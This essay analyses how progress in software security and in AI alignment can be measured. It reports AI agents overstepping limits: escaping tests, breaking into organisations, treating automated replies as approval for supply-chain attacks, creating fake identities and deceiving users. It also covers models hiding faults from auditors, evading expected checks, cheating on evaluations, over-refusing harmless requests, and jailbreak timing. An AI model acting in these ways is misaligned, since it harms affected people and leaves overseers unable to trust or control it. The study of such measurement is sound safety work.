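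Healey also wants policymakers to predict, before they act, whether a curve should drop suddenly, level off or only grow more slowly. That would help, because people can explain most of these indicators either way afterwards. For example, *Is Defense Winning?* (Healey, Jain and Dab, 2024) lists an increase in the number and price of zero-days as a sign of success. In the first table, a rise in both suggests more demand from attackers. That could still be a sign of success if attackers want more zero-days because old flaws and stolen passwords no longer work, but it could equally mean that more governments have started buying them.

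To tell which, one would check whether the easier methods are declining. The shift to harder methods in Verizon's data since 2021 supports Healey and Jain. Google's 2026 data is evidence against them, because the monthly number of newly disclosed flaws that attackers exploited after a patch was public doubled. Verizon's findings can also be read in two ways. Breaches that began with an exploited vulnerability almost tripled in one year. Healey and Jain would count this as progress if criminals were hacking because they could no longer just log in, but Veracode's *2025 State of Software Security* (2025) cites the same increase as evidence of a growing threat.

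Healey, Jain and Dab accept that many of their indicators are ambiguous on their own, but think they are more informative together. That is true if the indicators are ambiguous in different ways, as price and tally are. Adding another indicator that also rises with demand doesn't help distinguish demand from better defence.

### What losses add

Data on losses can show whether improvements in code reach the people who depend on it, and the trend in losses is bad. According to Healey and Jain, Cyentia found that the median loss per incident in 2025 was about 15 times as high as in 2008, and nearly eight times as high relative to the victim's revenue. The FBI's total for reported losses also rose sharply. Of the measures Healey and Jain examined, only insurance payouts for catastrophic incidents were clearly falling.

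Software could still have improved during those years, because businesses came to depend on it more, which can raise the loss from each attack. Suppose that in 2008 an attack shut down a clinic's computers for a day, and the clinic lost $20,000 while its staff worked on paper. If the clinic now keeps its records, prescriptions and door locks on the network, the same shutdown might cost $300,000, even though the attacker did nothing new and the software may be no easier to break. Dividing losses by revenue adjusts for the growth of the business but not for the larger share of its work that now depends on computers.

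**Reporting rules** also change the figures. Healey expected the government to get much fuller data from a US law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report incidents. But the first years under such a law would be hard to compare with earlier ones. Companies that used to disclose only large, embarrassing incidents would have to report small ones too, so the count would rise and the median loss would probably fall, even if criminals behaved as before.

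Counting other kinds of official response has a similar problem. Healey and Jain found that no government or US state declared an emergency over a cyber incident before 2015, and that declarations have since become more common. But most of these declarations were issued over the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which disrupted fuel supplies. The number of declarations therefore depends on how many states that pipeline served as well as how often attackers succeed.

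Criminals' choices affect losses too. Healey reports that faster detection pushed some ransomware gangs from encrypting whole companies across many sites to simpler, quicker attacks. This would produce more incidents with smaller losses. Ransom payments can also fall while victims lose more, since a company that refuses to pay may spend heavily on rebuilding its systems. This is one way to reconcile the 35 percent drop in ransomware revenue in 2024 with Cyentia's finding that losses from ransomware were growing.

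Insurance payouts for catastrophes have fallen, but catastrophes are rare enough that a few years of low payouts could be luck. Payouts can also fall because insurers cover less.

### Has tested software improved?

The Veracode data are among Healey and Jain's strongest evidence that software is getting better. Veracode sells tests that look for flaws in customers' programs by examining code without running it (static scans), probing running programs, or checking the outside libraries that a program uses. It reports that the share of programs with none of the mistakes on the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of critical risks in web applications, rose from 32 percent to 52 percent in five years.

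*Are We Winning?*, a pseudonymous essay, points to bad news in the same report. Almost half of programs still fail, and the average time to fix a flaw rose from 171 days to 252, which Veracode (2025) itself announced as a 47 percent increase.

The two repair times are different statistics. The 171 days in Veracode's *State of Software Security Volume 10* (2019) are the mean for flaws that developers had already fixed, and the median was 59 days. The 252 days are a half-life, the time until developers have fixed half of all the flaws found, including those still open.

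Suppose a scan finds ten flaws on one day. Developers fix five of them, after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 400 days, and never fix the rest. The fixed flaws took a mean of 100 days and a median of 30, but the half-life, the time until half of all ten flaws were fixed, is 400 days. A company could report a fourfold increase in fix time by switching from the mean to the half-life, even though no developer worked more slowly.

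Veracode (2020) provides a better starting point, estimating that customers took about six months to fix half of their flaws. The rise from six months to 252 days is about 40 percent, so the critics may well be right that repairs got slower. Some of the increase could come from a change in what Veracode tested. Customers took 12 months to fix half of the flaws in outside libraries, compared with eight months for their own code, so checking more libraries would lengthen the overall half-life. Veracode's 2025 data also exclude mass closures, in which thousands of flaws seemed to disappear at once because someone had scanned the wrong files. If the 2020 figure still included such false repairs, it was too low.

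The optimistic figures have similar problems. In static scans alone, the share of programs with severe flaws fell from 34 percent in the first report to 20 percent in 2019 and 16 percent in 2025. Across all types of scan, the share was 56 percent in 2025. Veracode's list of key findings compares this with the 20 percent from static scans in 2019 and gives an increase of 181 percent. The same report therefore shows both a fall and a large rise in severe flaws. The fall is more believable because it at least compares results from the same type of scan.

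The jump in the OWASP pass rate from 32 to 52 percent is less certain. The 32 percent came from programs' first scans in 2019, while the 52 percent matches Veracode's 2025 result for all types of scan combined. Veracode's chart for static scans alone appears to show that 68.6 percent of programs had an OWASP flaw in 2024. That would be a pass rate of about 31 percent, no better than in 2019, although Veracode describes the failure rate on that chart as steadily declining.

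Even the static scans cover different software each year. The number of programs scanned grew from 1,591 in the first report to 85,000 in 2019 and 457,000 in 2025. Veracode's *State of Software Security Volume 11* (2020) notes that fewer new programs use C++, a language in which memory errors are easy to make, and warns that comparisons with earlier volumes may not make sense. Switching to safer languages is a real improvement, but an influx of small, simple programs would also lower the share of programs with severe flaws.

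The newest results are mixed. In Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security*, the half-life fell slightly to 243 days, and the share of programs with severe flaws fell from 56 to 51 percent. But OWASP failures rose from 48 to 50 percent, and flaws that were both severe and easy to exploit rose from 8.3 to 11.3 percent of all flaws. The share of organisations with known flaws left open for more than a year rose from 74 to 82 percent. The 2026 OWASP figure contradicts Aspen Digital's article, which still describes the OWASP improvement as accelerating, to 4 percentage points a year.

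Veracode benefits commercially from both alarming and improving figures, because alarming figures give companies a reason to buy tests and improving figures suggest that the tests work. For example, it reports a half-life of 5 months among teams that use its training product and 12.6 months among those that don't. Teams that pay for security training are probably more careful to begin with, so the training may explain only part of the difference.

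Still, Veracode has a repeatable search, which the CVE catalogue lacks. It could run one version of its static scanner on similar programs written in 2010, 2018 and 2026, much as a researcher could run one saved AI model against every version of Chrome. An old scanner would miss new kinds of mistake and couldn't read newer languages. But for mistakes people already knew how to find in 2010, it would be a much better test of whether programmers had improved than comparing the headline figures of successive reports.

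## Could AI misbehaviour be counted as software flaws and attacks are?

The CVE catalogue has many faults, but its readers know roughly what an entry represents. AI has no such catalogue, because the several organisations that list cases of AI systems acting against the wishes of their users or developers each count something different.

### What a catalogue of alignment failures would need

A catalogue like CVE needs an agreed definition of a failure, an identifier for each one, a case others can reproduce, and a fix someone can check. Software flaws meet these requirements fairly well. Anyone with the invented router's old code can send it a name longer than 64 bytes and see the name overflow into neighbouring memory. After the patch, they can send the same name and check that it no longer overflows.

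Defining an alignment failure is harder. Suppose the router company uses an AI agent, a system that runs commands to carry out tasks. Someone tells it to delete old test files, and it also deletes a customer's backup. It may have misread the instruction, or the instruction may have been vague. Or it may have identified the backup as off limits and deleted it anyway to finish the job. The customer loses the backup in all three cases, but only the last is clearly an alignment failure.

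Existing definitions avoid this problem by being much broader. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of a model's design. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes anything that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Either definition would cover biased decisions as well as jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into breaking its developer's rules. A jailbroken model does what its user wants but not what its developer wants, so a catalogue of alignment failures would need a rule for cases where the user and developer disagree.

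AI failures would be easy to number if people agreed on what counts as one failure. Under the usual CVE rule, two mistakes are separate flaws if the developer could fix one without fixing the other. This rule doesn't transfer well to AI models, because fixing a model may mean retraining it, which can change its behaviour in many situations at once. If an agent invents test results and later invents sales figures, it is unclear whether it has one flaw or two.

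Failures are also difficult to reproduce. Most people use models that run on the developer's servers, and Cattell and colleagues point out that users can't see which version they have and can't reproduce a problem after the developer has fixed it. A model may also behave differently when given the same task twice. Developers expect some mistakes, so a report that a spam filter missed one email is of little use, while a report of a reliable way to get past the filter is valuable. Other failures are unacceptable even once. For most failures between these extremes, a catalogue entry would need to include how often the failure happens.

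Checking a fix can take thousands of runs when the misbehaviour happens only occasionally. Suppose an agent deletes files it shouldn't in 2 percent of runs. The developer retrains it and sees no deletions in 50 runs. That would happen 36 percent of the time even if the retraining had no effect. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 runs without a deletion.

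Cattell and colleagues propose a counterpart to CVE called Common Flaws and Exposures. Developers would publish a fuller statement of what each model is for, so that people reporting flaws could compare its behaviour with that statement. An automated process would try to reproduce reported flaws, and an independent panel would settle disputes. Some of the missing parts can probably wait, since the security community formally established its shared lists of products and weakness types, and its severity scores, only in the mid-2000s, years after the CVE catalogue started.

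People who find a flaw in an AI system often don't know where to report it. Longpre and colleagues, who call AI flaw reporting "decades behind" software flaw reporting, compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Most identified the model only by name, although a developer also needs to know its version and the product through which the person used it. The researchers found no shared machine-readable format and little evidence that developers publish the reports or pass them to competitors whose models may have the same flaw.

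The reporting system FLARE-AI has six required questions and can send one report to many developers and databases. If people adopt it, the number of reports should rise even if the models stay the same, much as the count of zero-days rose when Apple and Google began labelling exploited flaws.

### What the existing lists count

The AI Incident Database numbers its entries, and by September 2026 it had reached at least number 1,697. In Incident 1697, a former police officer in California reportedly used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners. The system did what its user wanted, so this was a harm involving AI but not an alignment failure. Because the database includes such harms, its total is a poor measure of alignment.

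The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs an AI incident monitor with the opposite problem, because a single entry can cover many cases. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is one entry for a study that documented nearly 700 cases.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by the AI evaluation organisation METR, is closer to what an alignment forecaster wants. It includes only cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, and it leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It had 44 cases by June 2026. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what the agent did to avoid being caught).

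Its total mostly reflects what METR and the AI companies chose to include. Eighteen cases came from METR's own tests, where it found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and kept only the most interesting. Another 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two from companies that wished to stay anonymous. Anthropic may have seven times as many cases as OpenAI because it published more, rather than because its models behave worse.

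The severity scores may be more useful than the total. In 25 cases the agent both overreached and deceived, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. This is only somewhat reassuring, because an agent that did erase the evidence would be the least likely to appear on the list. METR says it can't rule out much more severe cases that companies missed or didn't report.

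### Scheming reports on X

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, tried to count misbehaviour during ordinary use. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for posts in which people shared AI conversations that had gone wrong. They looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour that was covert or misaligned but not both.

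Their search terms matched 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A cheap language model removed the obviously irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored each of these from 0 to 9. A score of at least 5 meant that the post gave clear evidence and that scheming-related behaviour was a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error. 895 posts met that threshold, and merging those about the same event left 698 incidents.

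In the highest-scoring case, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice. In another case, Claude wrote itself a message approving the release of a website, released it, and then claimed the message had come from the user. Most cases were milder, and 516 of the 698 got the lowest qualifying score.

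The number of incidents grew much faster than the number of posts.

| | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts mentioning AI with a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |
| Posts that passed the first filter | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Scheming-related incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |

Scoring errors could account for a large part of the 895 reports. The researchers compared Claude's scores with those of two experts on 52 posts, and Claude agreed with the experts' consensus slightly better than the experts had agreed with each other. But 52 posts are too few to detect a low error rate, and if Claude wrongly accepted only one in 500 of the 183,420 posts, about 370 of the reports would be false. Such errors are less likely to explain the growth, because a constant error rate would have produced only 1.7 times as many false reports in the last month.

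A real increase in misbehaviour is only one of the remaining explanations. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that people may have been using more agents, or paying more attention and posting better evidence. Better evidence could matter a lot because so many cases are right at the threshold. A full log instead of a cropped screenshot might raise a case's score from 4 to 5 without any change in what the agent did.

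The rise looks less steady in the later figures. CLTR's Loss of Control Observatory, which continues the count, recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) called this a record pace, although the earlier study had found 319 in the month to 12 March. If the method stayed the same, the monthly count fell by about half between March and June, then returned to roughly its March level in July.

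The count also misses most misbehaviour, because it includes a case only if someone notices it, recognises that it matters and posts about it on X. According to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), most of the 2026 cases came from software developers who used AI at work. Like the count of zero-days caught in use, this count depends on detection and disclosure. Successful deception is less likely to be detected, so the count is least reliable for the behaviour that CLTR most wants to find.

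### The laboratory incidents of 2026

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, disclosed that autonomous agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own and had escaped from an internal security test. Later in July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during its tests, after a mistake left a test environment connected to the internet. In September the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and read non-public files. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) lists all three incidents.

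The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident. CyberScoop reports that on 28 July its staff noticed unusual data transfers from their research systems through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had been attacking real people and organisations while trying to solve a security challenge. The agents had created fake identities on GitHub, manipulated maintainers of software projects and sent deceptive emails.

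AISI's case would add one to a count of incidents, 10 to a count of affected test runs (out of 122), and 19 to a count of separate actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that researchers tied all 19 actions to "a few connected behaviors". The Hugging Face attack is even harder to count because hundreds of agents reportedly worked together on it.

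A yearly count of such disclosures would have the same weaknesses as the count of zero-days. AISI noticed its agents because of odd traffic, and might have missed them if they had used an ordinary connection. The public first heard of the Hugging Face attack from the victim, so an attack on a victim with poorer monitoring might never have become public. Several disclosures came within about a month, perhaps because the models of that summer were unusually likely to attack, or because the first disclosure prompted other organisations to search their records.

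The number of incidents also depends on how testers set up their experiments. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. On 1 October AISI described security changes it had since made to its tests. If other laboratories make similar changes, the number of incidents may fall because agents can no longer reach the internet, even if they would attack just as often if they had access.

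### What a rate would add

Most of these counts would be easier to interpret with a denominator, such as the number of hours that agents ran. Suppose people ran agents for 1 million hours in October and 10 million in February, and the agents misbehaved once every 10,000 hours in October and once every 20,000 hours in February. Incidents would rise from 100 to 500, about the growth that CLTR found, even though the agents misbehaved half as often per hour.

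AI companies know how much people use their models, but outsiders mostly don't. Publishing figures on agent use would therefore improve CLTR's count more than searching a second social network would, though both would help.

The choice of denominator also affects the trend. If agents misbehave once every 10,000 hours and a typical task takes ten minutes, one task in 60,000 goes wrong. If people then give them tasks that take five hours, one in 2,000 does. The failure rate per task would be 30 times higher, even though the rate per hour had not changed. People who trust agents more may also give them riskier work, and an agent can do more harm in an hour of running a hospital's servers than in an hour of sorting email. Rates would need to be compared across similar work, and they would still include only the failures that someone noticed.

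### Running the same test on every model

Alignment researchers can give each new model the same task, instructions and tools, and record how often it misbehaves. This keeps the amount of searching constant, which gives them an advantage over people who count software flaws. Veracode could do something similar by running one old scanner on programs from different years, but AI evaluators do it routinely.

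AISI published a result of this kind in September 2026, from simulated supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that others will install. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack without being asked in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

The test took place in a simulation with no internet access, and AISI switched off the filters that normally block attacks. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the model first received a summary of earlier failed attempts at its assigned task. Astra then chose a piece of outside software, wrote malicious code for it and created several fake identities. It submitted harmless contributions to gain the reviewer's trust and posted supportive comments from the other identities until the reviewer accepted the malicious code.

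Astra often asked for permission before attacking. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI then changed the instructions to explicitly limit the test to a list of local systems. Astra still sometimes completed an attack on a simulated internet target, Help Net Security reports.

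The rates of zero, 6.3 and 29.2 percent come from three models by one company in one type of situation, so they may not reflect a general trend. If AISI ran each model 48 times, which would fit the percentages, Sol completed three attacks and Astra 14. Chance could then easily explain the difference between GPT-5.5 and Sol, but is unlikely to explain the one between Sol and Astra.

The results also combine willingness to attack with skill. If Sol and Astra had each started an attack in 30 percent of runs, but Sol had completed a fifth of its attacks and Astra nearly all of them, AISI's results would have been almost the same. The rate of completed attacks can therefore rise from one model to another even if both are equally well aligned. Astra is certainly the more skilled attacker. In another AISI test, described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026),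 it took over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. Skill probably isn't the whole explanation, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activities more often.

OpenAI's own test ranked the two models the other way round. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI calls the model better aligned than Sol, partly because of a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra got 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and Sol got 73, or about 6 and 13 for every 10,000 tasks. That difference is too large to be chance. But Astra got more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

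Both results may well be right. OpenAI used tasks from its own employees' work, while AISI used a security challenge in which the assigned route kept failing and the filters were off. Astra may be better behaved in ordinary work and more dangerous when a goal is hard to achieve within the rules. An overall score would need weights for the two kinds of situation, and there are no agreed weights.

A fixed test, like an old software scanner, also becomes less informative once developers know about it. If OpenAI trained its next model on thousands of examples of refusing to create fake identities, the rate on AISI's test might fall to 1 percent while the model remained just as likely to steal credentials. AISI based its test on information from earlier incidents and thinks this method could scale up considerably, but it calls finding new kinds of failure an urgent open problem.

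### Models that recognise a test

Unlike the router's flaw, a model may behave differently for a tester than for a customer, because it can sometimes tell that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Help Net Security reports that AISI considers it the main limitation of the Astra result, and OpenAI's system card also lists it as a limitation.

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent in one experimental run. A change of that size could distort comparisons of test results over time. For example, if a model misbehaves in 10 percent of cases when it believes the situation is real and in 1 percent when it recognises a test, its measured failure rate would be 9.8 percent if it recognised 2 percent of tests. The measured rate would fall to 8.1 percent at 20.6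 percent recognition and to 1.9 percent at 90 percent recognition, even though the model's behaviour towards real users had not changed.

The error can also go in the other direction. A model that recognises a simulation may attack more freely because it thinks no one can get hurt, so AISI's 29.2 percent could be higher than the rate in real use. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note a related complaint from critics of scheming experiments, that some prompts encourage a model to play an evil AI. Researchers can't correct a result for awareness unless they know whether it raises or lowers the rate.

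Tests can be made more realistic, as OpenAI's simulation does by starting from real coding tasks, but realism is hard to achieve when the model can inspect its environment. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research, despite initial countermeasures. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, questions whether OpenAI should count some of Astra's better behaviour as good news and suggests it may be a warning sign.

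Another reply is to monitor real use, where there is no test for the model to recognise. CLTR does this from outside the AI companies, using public posts, and OpenAI says it is broadly deploying monitoring for misalignment. But monitoring finds failures only after they have begun to affect real people, and the company that holds the records decides what to publish. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also found cases in which a model wrongly concluded that a real user was testing it and changed its answers accordingly, so monitoring real use doesn't entirely avoid the problem.

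Developers could also compare how often a model misbehaves in simulated tasks and in similar real ones. If OpenAI ran the same monitor on both and published the rates, a much lower rate in the simulation would suggest that the model behaves better when it suspects a test. Matching rates would be weaker evidence that it behaves the same way in both, since a model that hid its misbehaviour from the monitor in both settings would also produce them.

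## Does anything in AI alignment correspond to exploit cost and exploit prices?

AISI's supply-chain simulation measures how often a model misbehaves, whereas exploit cost measures how much work someone has to do to make a system fail. AI researchers have begun to record that kind of work too, but mostly for a related problem rather than alignment itself.

### Hours to defeat a safeguard

AI companies try to stop people from using their models to commit crimes, such as making biological weapons. They train the models to refuse, and often add separate monitoring programs that block harmful answers. AISI's experts try to get past these safeguards and record how long it takes. They look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for a range of forbidden requests.

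AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Experts needed 10 minutes to defeat the older system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to defeat the newer one's. The UK government called this a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations.

This is the closest thing AI has to a published series for exploit cost, but it has only two points, and they measure different work. The experts found and applied an already public attack on the older system, but had to develop their own for the newer one. This is like comparing the time it takes to use a published software exploit on an unpatched machine with the time it takes to build a new exploit. If someone had posted a working attack on the newer system the day before, AISI might have needed only minutes for that one too.

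The result also depends on which systems and requests the testers choose. Davies, who leads this kind of work at AISI, called attack time a "pretty rough metric" in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025). His team took about 30 minutes to break some companies' latest models and about five hours to break others. One model took about five hours for biological requests and 10 minutes for other harmful ones. A series of measurements that switched companies could therefore change tenfold without anyone improving their safeguards. The government's wording suggests that the two systems tested were versions of one product, but AISI says only that they were two leading systems.

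Seven hours of expert time costs about $700 at the salary Ablon and Bogart used, compared with their estimate of $30,000 for a software exploit. The real gap is probably smaller, because the seven hours don't include the practice Davies' team had gained from two years of attacking models. A criminal might also have to start again after losing an account, since OpenAI can suspend accounts that its monitoring flags.

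A later figure comes from OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5. AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for that model's safeguards against cyber misuse. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't check whether the final ones worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem. We can't add the six hours to the earlier series, because these requests were about hacking rather than biology. The attackers' tools had also improved. In February, AISI had announced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

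Companies also publish refusal rates. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that gets through fell from 41 to 8.5 percent, or almost fivefold. This doesn't mean that finding a working jailbreak takes five times as much work, because an attacker can keep trying methods until one succeeds.

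A developer can also raise a model's refusal rate by making it refuse more requests of every kind. In biology tests described by OpenAI, GPT-5.4 avoided unsafe answers to 95.5 percent of dual-use requests, which concern research with both peaceful and harmful uses, but it wrongly refused 30 percent of harmless requests. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided unsafe answers to 91.1 percent of the dual-use requests and wrongly refused about 1 percent of the harmless ones. The newer model looks worse if judged by the dual-use score alone.

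OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 GPU hours (about 80 years on one GPU) for automated searches for universal jailbreaks before GPT-5.6's general release. The CVE catalogue has no equivalent measure of search effort. If OpenAI published the search effort and the number of jailbreaks found for every release, outsiders could see whether the same amount of searching was finding fewer jailbreaks.

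### A well-guarded model can have the wrong aims

All of these figures measure how well a system resists its users. Suppose one model does exactly what its owner asks and never deceives anyone, but a thief needs only five minutes to get it to write an exploit. Another model invents results whenever it gets stuck, but experts need 50 hours to defeat its monitoring programs. The second model scores 600 times better on attack time, even though it is less honest.

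The two kinds of measure have already given conflicting results for a real model. Astra refuses more jailbreak attempts than Sol, but it also completed more unrequested attacks in AISI's simulation, partly because it is more skilled. Jailbreak tests wouldn't have revealed those unrequested attacks.

Still, jailbreak resistance is partly a matter of alignment, because a model that follows its developer's rules when a user pushes it to break them is behaving as the developer intended. But AISI attributes the recent progress to several layers of defence, including safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks. Monitoring can block a harmful answer without making the model less likely to produce one.

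### The cost of an audit

A closer counterpart to exploit cost is the work an auditor must do to find a fault in a model's aims. Researchers can measure this by planting a fault and asking auditors to find it. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Marks and colleagues gave a model the objective of exploiting flaws in the scoring used to train it, and trained it to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

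Three out of four is a success rate, and turning it into a cost would require each team's hours and a record of what it could inspect. Access can decide the result. In a later game, AISI's auditors looked for models that deliberately underperformed on tests, and could not identify them through conversation alone. Human teams also can't repeat a game once they know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the teams with an AI agent that starts afresh each time. They planted 14 faults, such as flattering users or inventing citations, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model anyone can download. They planted each fault by training on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, producing 56 models in all.

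The agent could write 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words) before making ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs when it could only chat with the model and in 58 percent with the best extra tool.

These runs can give a rough estimate of how many tokens it takes to find a particular fault. One model had learned to be sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific laws came up. The agent found this in one run out of 16, or about 400,000 tokens per success. With a tool that generated many different prompts for the model, it succeeded in 15 runs out of 16, or about 27,000 tokens per success, leaving out the tool's own output. The tokens needed per success fell by more than 90 percent although the model was the same, much as AI tools made Chrome exploits cheaper to build while Chrome's defences improved.

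That model was one of 12 that the researchers had used while developing their tools, which may exaggerate the gain. But they found a similar gain for a fault they hadn't used in development, which was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The agent rarely noticed this fault by chatting with the models, but found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs with the right tool.

An increase in the work needed to audit a model is harder to interpret than a rise in exploit cost. Defenders benefit when exploits take more work to build, but when auditors need more work to find a fault in a model's aims, the fault may be rarer or the model may be better at hiding it. In AuditBench, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest, averaged across tools. Both groups had the same 14 faults and differed only in how the researchers had planted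 and concealed them, so treating difficulty as a sign of alignment would have favored the models that hid their faults best.

Something similar could happen with ordinary models. OpenAI reports that in AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid checks it expected. Monitors with access to its reasoning still worked well, but those with access only to its actions were much less reliable. Auditing could therefore become much more expensive if a company stopped giving outsiders access to a model's reasoning.

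Auditors also can't confirm a discovery as easily as exploit builders, who can test whether an exploit opens the router. AuditBench has an answer key, but an auditor of a new model has nothing to check suspicions against. One tool altered the models' internal activity to make them more honest, and they often reported faults they didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3 percent.

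### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Software testers use planted faults too. Suppose the router company hides 20 flaws in its code and asks testers to find as many flaws as they can. They find 15 of the planted flaws, or 75 percent, and 30 natural ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the 30 are also 75 percent of the natural flaws, so there were 40 natural flaws and ten have not been found. This method is similar to the two-search estimate, with the company's list of planted flaws replacing one of the searches.

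If the testers find natural flaws only a third as easily, the 30 they found are 25 percent of the total, so there were 120 and 90 remain. The estimate of remaining flaws rises from 10 to 90 because of an assumption the testers can't check with these data.

Planted faults in AI models may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that the narrow training used to plant a fault changes a small and recognisable part of a model's internal workings. A fault that emerged over months of ordinary training might be more spread out. Their auditing agent was also told that a behaviour had been planted, while someone auditing a new product doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

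On the other hand, AuditBench trained its models specifically not to confess. Many natural faults may be easier to notice because nobody has tried to hide them. A tool could therefore do better or worse on natural faults than its AuditBench score suggests, depending on which faults auditors care about.

OpenAI has a small test that uses natural faults, which avoids the artificiality of planting them. In six tasks from an evaluation of how well models debug OpenAI's research, a model has to rediscover misaligned behaviour or a badly designed training environment from a real experiment, without a hint about what to look for. But OpenAI's staff had already found all six problems, so the test leaves out any that were too hard for them to find. Six cases are also too few to estimate the success rate reliably.

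### Could such a fault have a price?

A government that buys a phone exploit can break into a phone of its choosing. Someone who discovers that an AI agent occasionally invents test results has nothing comparable to sell, because the failure would harm whoever was using the agent, and a buyer couldn't direct it at an enemy.

A government might pay someone to give a popular model a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, which is one of AuditBench's planted behaviours, but it would be paying for sabotage rather than for a flaw that a researcher had found. If a researcher found a phrase that made an agent ignore its owner's instructions, a broker might well buy it. The fault would then be a vulnerability in the ordinary sense, and its price would depend on the access it gave.

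Exploit buyers also pay for secrecy, because publication leads to a patch. The people who most need to know about a fault in a model's aims, such as its developer, customers and regulators, mostly want it fixed. So there is little reason for a market in secret alignment faults to develop, and there are no competing buyers whose offers could show how hard the faults are to find.

Bounties are the obvious substitute for exploit prices. AI companies can pay people who get past their safeguards. In November 2024, AISI offered a bounty for new evaluations and for software that helps models act as agents. In 2025, AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre examined how far vulnerability disclosure could be adapted to AI safeguards. These efforts concern safeguards and tests for dangerous capabilities, but a developer could extend the idea to a model's aims.

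Suppose a company offers $20,000 for a repeatable case in which its agent deceives a user during ordinary work, and nobody claims the reward for a year. Deception may be rare, finding it may cost more than $20,000, or nobody may have tried. Raising the reward until somebody claims it would be more informative than keeping it fixed. If somebody claims it at $150,000, that person probably expected the search to cost no more than that. The company would still have to exclude cases in which the researcher had encouraged the model to play a villain.

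The price of a common failure would be close to zero. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A developer that paid a bounty for any single case of cheating would therefore learn little from it. Bounties for severe failures, or for kinds that nobody had reported before, would make more sense.

**Insurance** premiums would be a different kind of price. An insurer that covers damage by AI agents loses money if it underestimates the risk, so it has a reason to estimate the risk accurately. If it expects one customer in 100 to have a $500,000 claim each year, it must charge each customer $5,000 a year to cover the claims, plus something for its costs and profit.

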